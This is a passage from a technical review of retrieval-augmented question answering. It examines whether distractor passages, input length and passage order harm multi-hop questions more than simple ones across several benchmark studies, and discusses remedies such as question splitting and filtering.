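| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 48 |

Correlated errors cannot explain these gaps, because they would raise the predicted scores. The prediction is lowest if the errors never coincide. Qwen3-14B would then fail a different 4% of the questions at each hop and still score 0.84 on four hops. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 0.48, but its observed score is 0.09.

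If errors simply compounded across hops, Qwen3-14B's scores would imply that its success rate on each hop falls from 0.96 in one-hop questions to 0.87 with two hops, 0.65 with three and 0.55 with four. At 500 tokens, the same calculation gives about 0.99 or more for every chain length. So a hop seems to be harder in a longer chain, but only when the input is long and noisy.

### What else changes with the number of hops

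Some of the excess may come from how Wan and colleagues built the questions. Their one-hop questions ask only about the first link in a chain. If the later links are harder, perhaps because their names are easier to confuse, the predictions based on one-hop scores are too high.

The position of the facts also changes with the number of hops. In a one-hop question, the fact is in the middle of the input. For longer chains, the facts are spread across the input and out of order, and the first one needed always comes last. In a four-hop input, the order is second, fourth, third, first. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the later facts before it has the names that show they are relevant. Step-by-step reasoning lets it look back at them, but there is no version with the facts in their natural order to show how much this ordering hurts performance.

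Questions with more hops also come with more hard distractors. The published algorithm multiplies their number by 1.6 for two hops, 2.2 for three and 2.8 for four, even when the total length stays the same. A rough way to allow for this is to compare long chains in short inputs with one-hop questions in longer ones, assuming the number of distractors grows in proportion to length. A three-hop question at 4,000 tokens then has about as many distractors as a one-hop question at 8,800. Qwen3-14B's one-hop score at 10,000 tokens predicts 0.88 for three hops, but the model scored 0.72. A four-hop question at 2,000 tokens has fewer distractors than a one-hop question at 8,000. The one-hop score there, 0.98, predicts 0.92 for four hops, but the model scored 0.77. The extra distractors therefore explain at most part of the excess.

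Noise is harder to separate from length, because inputs with more distractors are also longer. The one-hop scores show that length and noise together do little harm to a single lookup. But longer inputs could still hurt reasoning over several hops, even if the added text didn't distract the model.

The scoring also has two smaller problems. Wan and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy, so a wrong name that shared a word with the right one earned partial credit. They capped each response at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning. None of these problems looks large enough to explain a gap of 60 or 70 points. The result is good evidence that these two models lose more on chain questions than compounding predicts, at least in artificial text full of near-identical sentences.

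### A benchmark where complex questions lost less

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with more natural text in *Magic Mushroom*. Their public test set has 1,584 simple questions from Natural Questions and 841 complex ones from HotpotQA. Each input contains ten passages, and the noise ratio ranges from 0 to 100%. Some of the noise is irrelevant or useless, but much of it is false because a language model rewrote true passages to contain wrong facts. GPT-4 graded the answers, with partial credit.

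The table gives the scores without noise, in per cent, and the points lost at noise ratios of 80% and 100%. The models received the passages with a plain instruction to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested simple questions at 70% and 90% rather than 80%, so their losses at 80% are estimated from the average of those two scores.

| Model | No noise: simple / complex | Lost at 80%: simple / complex | Lost at 100%: simple / complex |
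|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42 / 35 | 16 / 3 | 34 / 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 / 84 | 32 / 15 | 66 / 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82 / 91 | 18 / 10 | 53 / 25 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84 / 84 | 29 / 15 | 61 / 39 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 84 / 89 | 19 / 12 | 56 / 34 |

Every model lost more accuracy on simple questions. The choice of scale for measuring the loss cannot explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1% on both types without noise. At moderate noise ratios, accuracy on complex questions hardly fell. Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.3% on them with 60% noise, slightly more than with none. The same pattern appeared at 80% and 100% noise when the models wrote notes on the passages before answering.

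All five models did better on complex questions with pure noise than with no passages, probably because the noise for these questions still contains some of the needed facts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 51.2% with pure noise and 25.1% with no passages. On simple questions, pure noise did harm, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score from 36.8% to 18.0%.

The instructions for writing the noise help explain the difference. For simple questions, the language model that wrote the false passages saw the question and its answer, and had to replace the facts that mattered. For complex questions, it saw only a gold passage and had to change its meaning in some way. One example changes a sentence about a radio station that plays Hindi and regional music to say that the station has stopped playing regional music. The changed sentence would still support the right answer to a question about the Hindi music.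 Zhang and colleagues also made the low-quality noise for complex questions by altering gold passages, while for simple questions they altered other Wikipedia passages on the topic. As a result, altered gold passages make up 17 of the 31 noise passages available for each complex question, but only 10 of the 31 for each simple one.

It is also unclear whether one gold passage is enough to answer a complex question. The paper describes gold passages as complete, but its formal definition also allows a passage with only a fragment of the evidence. The instructions for complex questions suggest fragments, since they call for rewordings of one input document and the example is a single sentence. If each question's ten gold passages were five rewordings of one fact and five of another, four chosen at random at a noise ratio of 60% would miss one of the facts on about 5% of questions, and two chosen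 at 80% would miss one on 44%. The four larger models' scores on complex questions did fall by 10 to 16 points between these ratios. Missing facts would make complex questions look more fragile than they are, so the facts left in the noise must have more than offset this effect.

### Complex questions that one passage can answer

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, also included both types of question and a gold-only condition. They made questions from seven existing sets multiple-choice, with four options: the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". The next table compares percentage accuracy with only gold evidence and after adding on-topic passages that lack the answer.

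| Question set | Type | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Simple | 93.1 → 90.6 | 97.0 → 90.5 |
| RGB | Simple | 80.0 → 80.0 | 76.3 → 74.0 |
| HotpotQA | Complex | 97.8 → 95.6 | 98.4 → 96.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | Complex | 79.8 → 81.0 | 78.0 → 80.4 |
| Bamboogle | Complex | 87.2 → 93.6 | 94.4 → 92.0 |
| StrategyQA | Complex | 73.4 → 69.4 | 67.0 → 64.0 |
| TempQA | Complex | 91.9 → 93.0 | 94.6 → 90.3 |

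Complex questions showed no sign of an extra loss. The largest loss, 6.5 points, was on Natural Questions, and four of the ten results for complex sets were gains. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, especially on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

However, the models may not have had to combine anything. The instructions for writing evidence specify one short text of up to 50 words that supports the answer. For example, working out who was governor of Oregon when the film *Shanghai Noon* came out normally takes two facts, the film's release date and the governor at that time. The example evidence gives both, stating that John Kitzhaber was governor when the film came out in 2000. Wu and colleagues also used an automatic check to keep only evidence that supports the answer by itself. Such evidence turns a complex question into a simple one, so the results show only that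 distractors do no more harm to questions with complicated wording than to those with simple wording.

Passages that supported a wrong answer did far more damage, but again the damage did not differ consistently between simple and complex questions. Llama3-8B lost 34 and 44 points on the two simple sets. On the complex sets, it lost 54 points on HotpotQA, 59 on 2WikiMQA, and 24 to 30 on the other three. To handle such passages, a model must choose between conflicting claims, which is a different problem from ignoring passages that contain none of the needed facts.

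### Math problems and specialist documents

The noise in *Magic Mushroom* leaks facts, and Wu and colleagues put the evidence in a single passage, so models don't need to combine facts from several. Math word problems avoid both difficulties, because each step uses its own numbers and an irrelevant statement can be truly irrelevant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varies the number of reasoning steps and the number of irrelevant statements, from 1 to 15. The accuracy of all six models tested fell as the number of irrelevant statements increased, and it fell more steeply on problems with more steps.

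On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen, while GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both models lost 24 percentage points, though the paper describes GPT-4.1's decline as steeper. Relative to its starting accuracy, GPT-4.1 did lose more, 92% compared with 56% for Grok-3-Beta.

Compounding could explain much of this. If a solution counts only when all five steps are right, Grok's scores would fit a drop in the success rate per step from about 85% to 72%, and GPT-4.1's a drop from about 76% to 46%. Showing a loss beyond compounding would require predicting the scores on long problems from those on short ones, which is possible with Wan and colleagues' scores.

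*RARE* (2025) uses documents closer to those a company might search, with 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy. Simple questions got higher robustness scores than chain questions in most subject areas and under most perturbations, and the gap was larger for small models. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' claim. But if the scores partly reflect how often models answer correctly, simple questions would score higher even if perturbations harmed both types equally.

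### Complex questions without a simple comparison

Noise can still greatly lower the scores of models much stronger than those in RGB. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with several kinds of distractors. Hard distractors lowered its score from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG and from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, while random documents lowered it by only three and two points, respectively. On SealQA, a set of difficult web-search questions, hard distractors lowered its score by less than two points.

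These results show that noise can hurt complex questions badly, but they include no matching set of simple questions for comparison. A large loss may also have causes other than the need to combine passages. On BBEH-Mini, a reasoning test that does not depend on retrieved passages, hard distractors cut Gemini's score from 70.2% to 35.2%.

*Bactrainus* (2025) compares different kinds of complex question within HotpotQA. When the models received all ten passages instead of only the sentences with the needed facts, F1 fell from about 75 to 57 for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 80 to 59 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model was five points better with clean evidence but only about one point better with noise. F1 fell substantially for both bridge questions (mostly chains) and comparisons (parallel questions). Part of the drop may come from the other sentences in the gold passages, which the clean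 condition leaves out.

The number of facts had little effect in the same study. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.9 F1 on questions with two supporting facts, 79.2 with three and 83.3 with four or more. HotpotQA counts each supporting sentence as a fact, and its questions need only two passages, so a higher count often means more sentences from the same passage. These results therefore do not contradict the steep falls that Wan and colleagues found with longer chains.

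In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), accuracy fell as problems required more concepts, even when the models received only the concepts each problem needed. This is evidence that complex problems are harder, but not that noise hurts them more.

### Equal numbers of passages, unequal noise

Another approach is to give both question types the same number of ordinary search results. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, and a response should cover all of the several correct answers, so it resembles a set of parallel questions. They gave eleven models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages per question.

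For most models, average accuracy across the three sets rose as the number of passages grew. All eleven models scored above 80% on each of three measures of robustness: how often answers with retrieval are at least as good as those without it, how often answers stay at least as good when passages are added, and how little the order of the passages matters. Cao and colleagues conclude that models are surprisingly robust with realistic search results, in contrast to earlier tests with artificial noise.

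These experiments cannot show whether complex questions lose more from noise, because a longer list of search results contains more distractors but may also contain more of the passages needed for the answer. A score could rise because the added facts outweighed a real loss from noise. The robustness measures are also hard to compare between question types. A question that the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval counts as robust, since retrieval has not made the answer worse. A harder set of questions can therefore look more robust because the model has fewer correct answers that retrieval could turn wrong.

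Complex questions may face more noise than simple ones even with the same number of passages. *ARMOR* (2026) sorted the passages that a retriever returned for chain questions and for the simpler questions that make them up. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 22% of the passages for the full questions were gold, 30% were related but not essential, and 48% were irrelevant. Across three question sets, the full questions generally had higher noise ratios than their parts. A study that compares the two types on ordinary search results could therefore find a larger loss on complex questions even if the model handled the same amount of noise equally well on both.

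## Experiments that separate the causes

When a system retrieves more passages, the input gets longer, the number of distractors grows, and the facts needed for a complex question may lie further apart. All three changed together in Wan and colleagues' tests. Other researchers have tried to change one at a time, but few of them compared simple and complex questions directly. Their experiments therefore help explain why noise does harm, but provide much less evidence about whether it harms complex questions more.

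### More passages, same length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, started with 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each with 20 passages. They removed distractors in stages, leaving 15, 10, 8 and finally only the two to four gold passages. To keep the length constant, they extended the remaining passages with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia pages. The needed facts stayed in roughly the same positions.

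Scores rose by 5 to 10% on average for most models as the passages became fewer, and by more for large models than for small ones. They should not have changed if length were the whole problem. Qwen2 was the exception, with similar scores throughout and slightly higher ones with 8 or 10 passages.

However, removing passages also changed the kind of noise, because it replaced distractors on related subjects with more text about subjects already in the input. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, the large models did better as the number of passages grew. More passages are therefore not harmful in themselves. Perhaps a random passage is easier to ignore than the extra text it displaces, which comes from the same article as a gold passage.

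### Whether random passages help

This result is similar to one from Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that adding random passages can raise accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms, or about 7 percentage points. Accuracy also rose when the added text came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to the instructions and the output limit. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 8B answered 15% of questions correctly with only the gold passage and 69% with 12 random passages added. But 74% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores.

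Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, dropped the five-token rule and the option to decline, and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3's accuracy was 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Adding random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points across the five models they tested. With differently worded instructions, Qwen2.5 7B still gained about two points from the random passages, so small benefits remain possible.

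Hard distractors reduced accuracy much more. In the original set-up, a single one lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to between 43% and 46%, depending on the gold passage's position. Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat this test with the better instructions, so the output limit may also explain part of that drop.

These were all simple questions, but the warning applies to Levy and colleagues' results too. With only the gold passages, Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 of 0.44, lower than the 0.50 of the much smaller Gemma-2 9B, and Llama-3.1-8B had only 0.19. Scores this low suggest that the Llama models often answered in full sentences, which lowers F1. If extra passages changed the length of the answers, the scores would change even if the models answered correctly just as often.

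### Length without distractors

Length can also lower accuracy without any distraction. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short math, coding and general knowledge problems. To check that the models could still find the facts, they asked for a word-for-word copy. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24%.

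The filler in that test was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so the model could use only the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the gap between their positions. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on school math problems and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers.

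Twenty passages from MuSiQue usually total 4,000 tokens or less. With a masked gap of 3,750 tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B lost about 2 to 11 points. Length may therefore account for some of the harm that studies with inputs of this size attribute to noise. Stronger models lost less. With up to 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the adding task and at most 8.5 points on the other tasks.

The adding task most resembles a complex question, because the input lists 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. But no version asks for just one variable, so the task cannot show whether length does more harm when a question needs several facts.

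Du and colleagues provide one such comparison, though it mixes the effects of length and noise. They tested GPT-4o on simple questions from SQuAD and complex ones from HotpotQA, using the versions in RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the simple set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the complex one. The extra loss of 5.8 points on the complex set agrees with Chen and colleagues' claim, but the standard error of that extra loss is about 3.5 points if each set has 500 questions, as the steps of 0.2 in the scores suggest.

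### Finding the passages or combining them

A model can get a complex question wrong because it overlooks a needed passage (a recognition failure) or because it finds all of them but fails to combine them (a synthesis failure). In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by naming the needed passages in the instructions ("The answer is in Document X and Document Y"). This should help a lot if the model has trouble finding the passages, but little if it has trouble combining them.

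Zhang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 MuSiQue questions and on 402 questions from NeoQA, a multiple-choice set about invented news events. Each input had 18 passages, two of them gold. They also ran one of the models, Qwen3-8B, in a mode that generates long reasoning before the answer.

Naming the gold passages raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model and the position of the passages. The largest gain with both passages in the last third of the input was 11.49 points. Gains on NeoQA were smaller. Across both sets, 62 of 72 comparisons, including all 36 on MuSiQue, were significant at the 0.05 level in McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. The published gains average several placements of the same questions. If the tests counted each placement as a separate question, the p-values are too small,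 but most of the MuSiQue gains are large enough to remain significant after a correction.

Hints that named the gold passages raised accuracy, and hints that named distractors lowered it. On 600 MuSiQue questions with both gold passages in the first third of the context, Qwen2.5-32B scored 38% without a hint, 47% when the hint named both gold passages and 19% when it named two distractors. When the gold passages were in different thirds and the hint named one of them along with a distractor, the model did better than without a hint.

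Zhang and colleagues point out that naming two passages also narrows the search from 18 candidates to two, which may make combining them easier. They therefore treat the gain as an upper bound on the effect of recognition failures. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.45% on MuSiQue with only the gold passages and 23.28% on average with 16 distractors added, a drop of about 17 points. Naming the gold passages recovered about 10 of those points. The other 7 may come from the length of the input, or from distractors that interfere even when the prompt names the gold passages.

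Recognition therefore seems to explain most of the damage that noise does here, but not most of the errors. Llama missed about 60% of the questions even in the gold-only condition, where it had no irrelevant documents to search through. Strict exact-match scoring accounts for some of these misses, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that looser marking would add only 8 to 15 points. The models had trouble with these questions even without noise, just as ChatGPT did with RGB's complex questions.

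According to the paper's abstract, "thinking" models match their gold-only scores even with noise. Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode did so on NeoQA but lost accuracy on MuSiQue, according to the appendix. Naming the gold passages on MuSiQue still raised its score by 2.6 to 5.4 points, so it had been overlooking some of them. These gains were smaller than without reasoning in every position, which suggests that reasoning had already overcome some of the recognition failures. Reasoning took about six times as many output tokens on NeoQA.

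### How often combining fails

Asking about each step separately is a more direct way to count synthesis failures. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) did this with chain questions from HotpotQA in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*. One question is which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first passage identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second shows that Temple became chief of protocol. To remove shortcuts, they discarded every question from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that the models could answer without all of its gold passages, which left 1,312 of about 3,400 questions.

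In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B received only the gold passages, in English and in translation. It was also asked about each step separately. When everything was in English, it answered both steps correctly in 14% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. In other languages and mixtures of languages, the figure ranged from 3% to 18%. In most failures, then, the model got at least one step wrong.

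The model can reach the correct final answer without getting every step right, though. In English, it had missed at least one step in about 12% of the questions whose final answer it got right. With passages in several languages, it missed the first step alone in up to 33% of such cases. It may use a passage to reach the final answer without being able to state the intermediate fact, so not every error fits neatly into recognition or synthesis.

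People also seem to find combining facts easy. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, gave 40 crowd workers questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the workers were given the answers to the separate steps, they got the final answer right 97% of the time. When they had to read the passages, they got 84% of the simple questions and 80% of the complex ones right. Each task had only about six questions, so this small gap may be due to which questions were chosen.

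In a chain question, a passage can be overlooked partly because it may share few words with the question. The passage about Shirley Temple has her name as its title, but the question never mentions her. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) scored passages by their similarity to the question for 543 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A gold passage without the answer, such as the one about the film, outscored a distractor about 93% of the time, compared with about 80% for a gold passage with the answer. These figures describe a similarity measure rather than a language model reading the whole input, but a model that has not yet worked out the first step may have the same difficulty. This would make chain questions more sensitive to distractors even if their gold passages did not interfere with each other.

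### Weakest link or compounding

Zhang and colleagues claim that the gold passage in the worse position, the "weakest link", limits accuracy. When the gold passages were in different thirds of the context, Ministral-8B's score on MuSiQue fell between what this claim predicts and what would be expected if errors on each passage were independent and compounded.

Their results on 2WikiMultiHopQA allow a sharper test, because position matters more there. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 736 two-step questions. The compounding prediction, which is not in the paper, is the geometric mean of the first two columns. Each split score is the average of three arrangements, with the gold passages in the first, fourth or sixth place of their thirds. The last column lists the three scores separately.

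| Model | Both in first third | Both in middle third | Compounding | Split, average | Split, by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 12.9 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 24.2 / 14.8 / 12.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 25.1 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 19.2 / 10.7 / 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 / 3.8 / 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 16.8 | 25.5 / 13.3 / 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 17.7 / 9.0 / 7.3 |

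If only the worse position affected the score, the split average would equal the score for the middle third. For all five models, it is closer to the compounding prediction, both on these questions and on the set's other 2,685.

The last column also casts doubt on the comparison. When both gold passages were in the first third, one of them always came first in the input, but in two of the three split arrangements neither did. In the other split arrangement, one gold passage came first, and every model beat the compounding prediction. The apparent weakest-link effect may therefore come largely from losing the advantage of having a gold passage first.

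One result fits neither explanation. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30.5% when the gold passages were split between the first and middle thirds, and 32.0% when both were in the middle. With 600 questions, the difference could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if distance between the passages lowered accuracy.

### Distance and order

Earlier studies did attribute errors to the distance between gold passages, the ones containing the needed facts. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) mixed gold passages with distractors, for 20 passages in total, using questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B generally did better when the gold passages were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Step-by-step reasoning raised most scores, but differences between positions remained.

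Baker and colleagues tested nine of the 190 ways to place two gold passages among 20. The adjacent placements included pairs at the very start and the very end of the input, where models tend to use information best. When the two passages are far apart, only one can be at each end. Some of the advantage of adjacent passages may therefore come from their position in the input rather than their closeness.

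Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, had a similar difficulty separating the effect of distance between gold passages from the effect of their position. They kept the last gold passage at the end of the input and put up to five distractors between each gold passage and the next. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MuSiQue generally fell as the distance grew, but adding distractors also moved the earlier gold passages further from the end towards the middle. After training on MuSiQue, the model was much less sensitive to the arrangement.

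In reply, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance between the two passages while keeping both in the same third of the input. On MuSiQue, this changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both passages to another third changed it by 8.3. They conclude that accuracy depends on where the passages are in the input, not on how far apart they are.

Their other results partly support this. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in the table above, when both gold passages were in the first third of the input, Ministral's accuracy fell from 32% when they were adjacent to 21% when they were five places apart. In the last third, the same increase in distance changed all five models' scores by no more than about half a point. At a distance of five, the second passage was at the very end of the input. If distance were harmful in itself, it should have lowered scores there too, unless the better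 position offset the effect.

The order of the passages is a separate factor. A language model reads from left to right, so if the passage about Shirley Temple comes before the one about the film, the model processes it without the context that makes her relevant. Huang and colleagues arranged the gold passages in the order of the reasoning and then in reverse. For models without special training, order made little consistent difference, with changes of at most about two points in either direction. Models trained on MuSiQue scored 1 to 4 points higher with the reasoning order than with the original mixed order, and 1 to 4 points lower with the reverse order.

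They also changed the attention of some models so that every passage could draw on all the others, and trained these models in the same way. The changed models scored higher and mostly depended less on the order of the passages. This suggests that part of the difficulty with chain questions comes from reading in one direction, a cause separate from noise.

The effects of order are small compared with the drops that Wan and colleagues found on chains of three and four steps, where the fact needed first always came last. But order may have mattered more in Wan and colleagues' experiments, because their inputs were much longer than Huang and colleagues' and the sentences were nearly identical.

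Meng and colleagues inserted distractors between the two gold passages for each multilingual question. Accuracy fell as they added more, and distractors on a topic similar to the first passage lowered it more than random ones did. Reversing the order of the two gold passages lowered accuracy further. Each added distractor made the input longer and noisier and also moved the gold passages farther apart, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of distance.

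The experiment also used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly despite missing one of the steps. Scores on questions selected this way are likely to fall after almost any change, because some of the original answers were lucky. The comparison between similar and random distractors is more reliable because both started from the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues made a comparable change on NeoQA while keeping the number of passages the same. NeoQA's usual distractors come from the same fictional series of events as the gold passages. Replacing them with distractors from other series raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 52% to 60%, compared with 69% when it received only the gold passages. Roughly half of the loss therefore depended on the distractors being closely related to the question, and the rest remained with unrelated ones.

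### No direct test of mutual noise

None of these experiments tests whether the gold passages for two parts of a question interfere with each other. That would require the swap described earlier, in which researchers ask the model for one fact and replace the other fact's gold passage. For example, they could ask only for the MVP of the 2022 Super Bowl and compare the model's accuracy when the input includes the Mahomes passage with its accuracy when an unrelated passage replaces it. Substituting the Brady passage as a second control would show whether the other fact's gold passage does more harm than an ordinary hard distractor. A brief search found no study that makes this swap, though one may exist.

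The closest thing to it is another experiment by Huang and colleagues, who removed the gold passage for the first step of MuSiQue questions. That passage is usually necessary. On two-step questions where Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the first fact without the passage, removing it lowered accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 40% to 15%. But when the model can produce that fact on its own, the passage is redundant, and removing it should raise accuracy if it was interfering with the later steps.

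On three-step questions of this kind, accuracy did rise, from 31% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B with step-by-step reasoning and from 37% to 54% for Flan-T5 XL, an older type of model. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 78 and 41 questions, with seven more correct answers in each. On two-step questions, accuracy fell for both models, from 40% to 30% and from 51% to 47%. The input also became shorter, because nothing replaced the removed passage.

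Chain questions are harder to use in this test because the first gold passage can both help and mislead. The passage about *Kiss and Tell* identifies Shirley Temple, but once the model has her name, the same passage is a hard distractor for the question about her government post. In a parallel question, the model can find each fact without the other fact's passage, so any harm from swapping that passage in would be easier to interpret. Researchers could split RGB's 100 complex English questions into their separate parts and run the test on those, but with so few questions they could detect only a large effect.

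## Remedies as tests of the explanation

Researchers have tried to improve answers to complex questions by splitting the question, filtering the passages, searching again and letting the model reason for longer. Each remedy removes a proposed cause of the extra loss. If that cause is real, the remedy should help complex questions more than simple ones and bring complex questions' accuracy closer to the level expected from compounding alone. However, most of this work aims to raise scores rather than test explanations, and few studies report how a remedy affects simple questions.

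### Splitting the question

Wan and colleagues built a system, InfoQA, to keep each request to the language model within its supposed capacity. One of their examples asks for the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of *Dune*. InfoQA works through it in a loop:

1. It asks only the first sub-question, who wrote *Dune*, and gives the model all the passages.
2. It puts the answer into the original question, which now asks about a film directed by Frank Herbert.
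3. It discards the model's reasoning and repeats the process with the rewritten question until it reaches the final answer.

On the synthetic chain questions, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.86 F1 over two to four hops with InfoQA, compared with 0.73 when it reasoned step by step in a single call. Extra computing explains little of this gain, since taking the majority answer from five separate attempts raised the average only to 0.75. One-hop scores rose only from 0.98 to 0.99, but they were already close to the maximum.

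Both methods scored 0.99 on one-hop questions at 4,000 tokens and 0.96 at 10,000, so compounding predicts the same scores for both on longer chains. Each cell gives the predicted F1, the single-call score and the InfoQA score.

| Hops | 4,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.76 / 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.97 / 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.27 / 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.96 / 0.49 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.09 / 0.30 |

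Splitting removed nearly all of the excess loss on four-hop questions at 4,000 tokens and most of it on two-hop questions at 10,000 tokens. Most of the excess remained on three- and four-hop questions at 10,000 tokens.

Part of what remained may come from the inputs, which contain more hard distractors for longer chains. Wan and colleagues also found that the rewritten question sometimes drops a condition, such as a date or a detail that tells two similar names apart, and the model then follows a plausible but wrong path. Such errors may also explain why, at 4,000 tokens, InfoQA scored 9 points lower on three-hop questions than on four-hop ones, too large a gap for chance with 300 questions of each. More noise or a heavier load should make the longer chain harder, so the wording of particular sub-questions is a likelier cause.

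*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) compares two ways of wording sub-questions. One version of its system wrote all the sub-questions before answering any of them. The other included each answer when writing the next sub-question, and its F1 was 10.5 points higher on MuSiQue and 5.2 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The choice made little difference on HotpotQA, where most questions have two hops.

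Wan and colleagues also removed parts of InfoQA to see what each contributed. Without the splitting step, the average on two to four hops fell to 0.65. But this version also averaged only 0.61 on one-hop questions, which need no splitting. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 0.98 on those. Removing the step must therefore have damaged the system in some other way, so the drop overstates the value of splitting. When they kept the sub-questions but left all the earlier reasoning in the input, the average on two to four hops was 0.78. By that measure, splitting alone added about 5 points over a single call, and clearing away old reasoning added another 8.

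Both main explanations predict that splitting the question will help. Under mutual noise, the Kupp and Mahomes passages compete because both match a question about the MVPs of 2022 and 2023. If the model only has to find the 2022 winner, the Mahomes passage has the wrong year and should be easier to reject. Under limited capacity, splitting helps because each call involves only one step. For chain questions, splitting may also help because the rewritten question contains a name the model can look for. Once the question mentions Shirley Temple, the passage about her is much easier to recognize.

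InfoQA's success therefore cannot show which explanation is right. InfoQA gives the model every passage in every call, so the gold passages for the other steps stay in the input. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to run the swap test described earlier, replacing those passages with ordinary distractors. They would also have to account for any performance lost through splitting itself. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) offers a model for this, although it splits the input rather than the question. It separates the losses due to input length, dependence between the pieces, and merging the partial answers.

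### Filtering out distractors

Filtering seems to test more directly whether noise is to blame, but it also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects in two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one, they started with about 102,000 tokens of hard distractors and 26,000 of random Wikipedia passages, and removed only hard distractors. In the other, they reversed the starting proportions and removed only random passages. In both experiments, the input shrank from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in steps of about 20,000.

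As Gao and colleagues shortened the input to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount whether they removed hard distractors or the other kind. The results diverged only in the last step, when removing hard distractors cut their share from 44% to 3%. In a further test, they removed both kinds in proportion, keeping the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80% throughout. The three accuracy curves largely overlapped, so until hard distractors are nearly gone, most of the gain from filtering seems to come from shortening the input.

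Their own attention formula does not predict that accuracy would rise when they removed only random passages. All 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the input and should have kept drawing attention away from the gold passage. Random Wikipedia passages may compete for attention more strongly than the repeated filler sentence used to measure the attention gap. Length probably also does harm on its own, since Du and colleagues still found harm when they blocked attention to the filler.

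HotpotQA was one of the four question sets, but Gao and colleagues do not compare its gains with those on the simple sets. Their inputs are also far longer than the five or ten passages of an ordinary RAG system. With only five or ten passages, a good filter might remove every hard distractor. Filtering did help when the number of hard distractors was close to zero, although they doubt that real systems often get that low.

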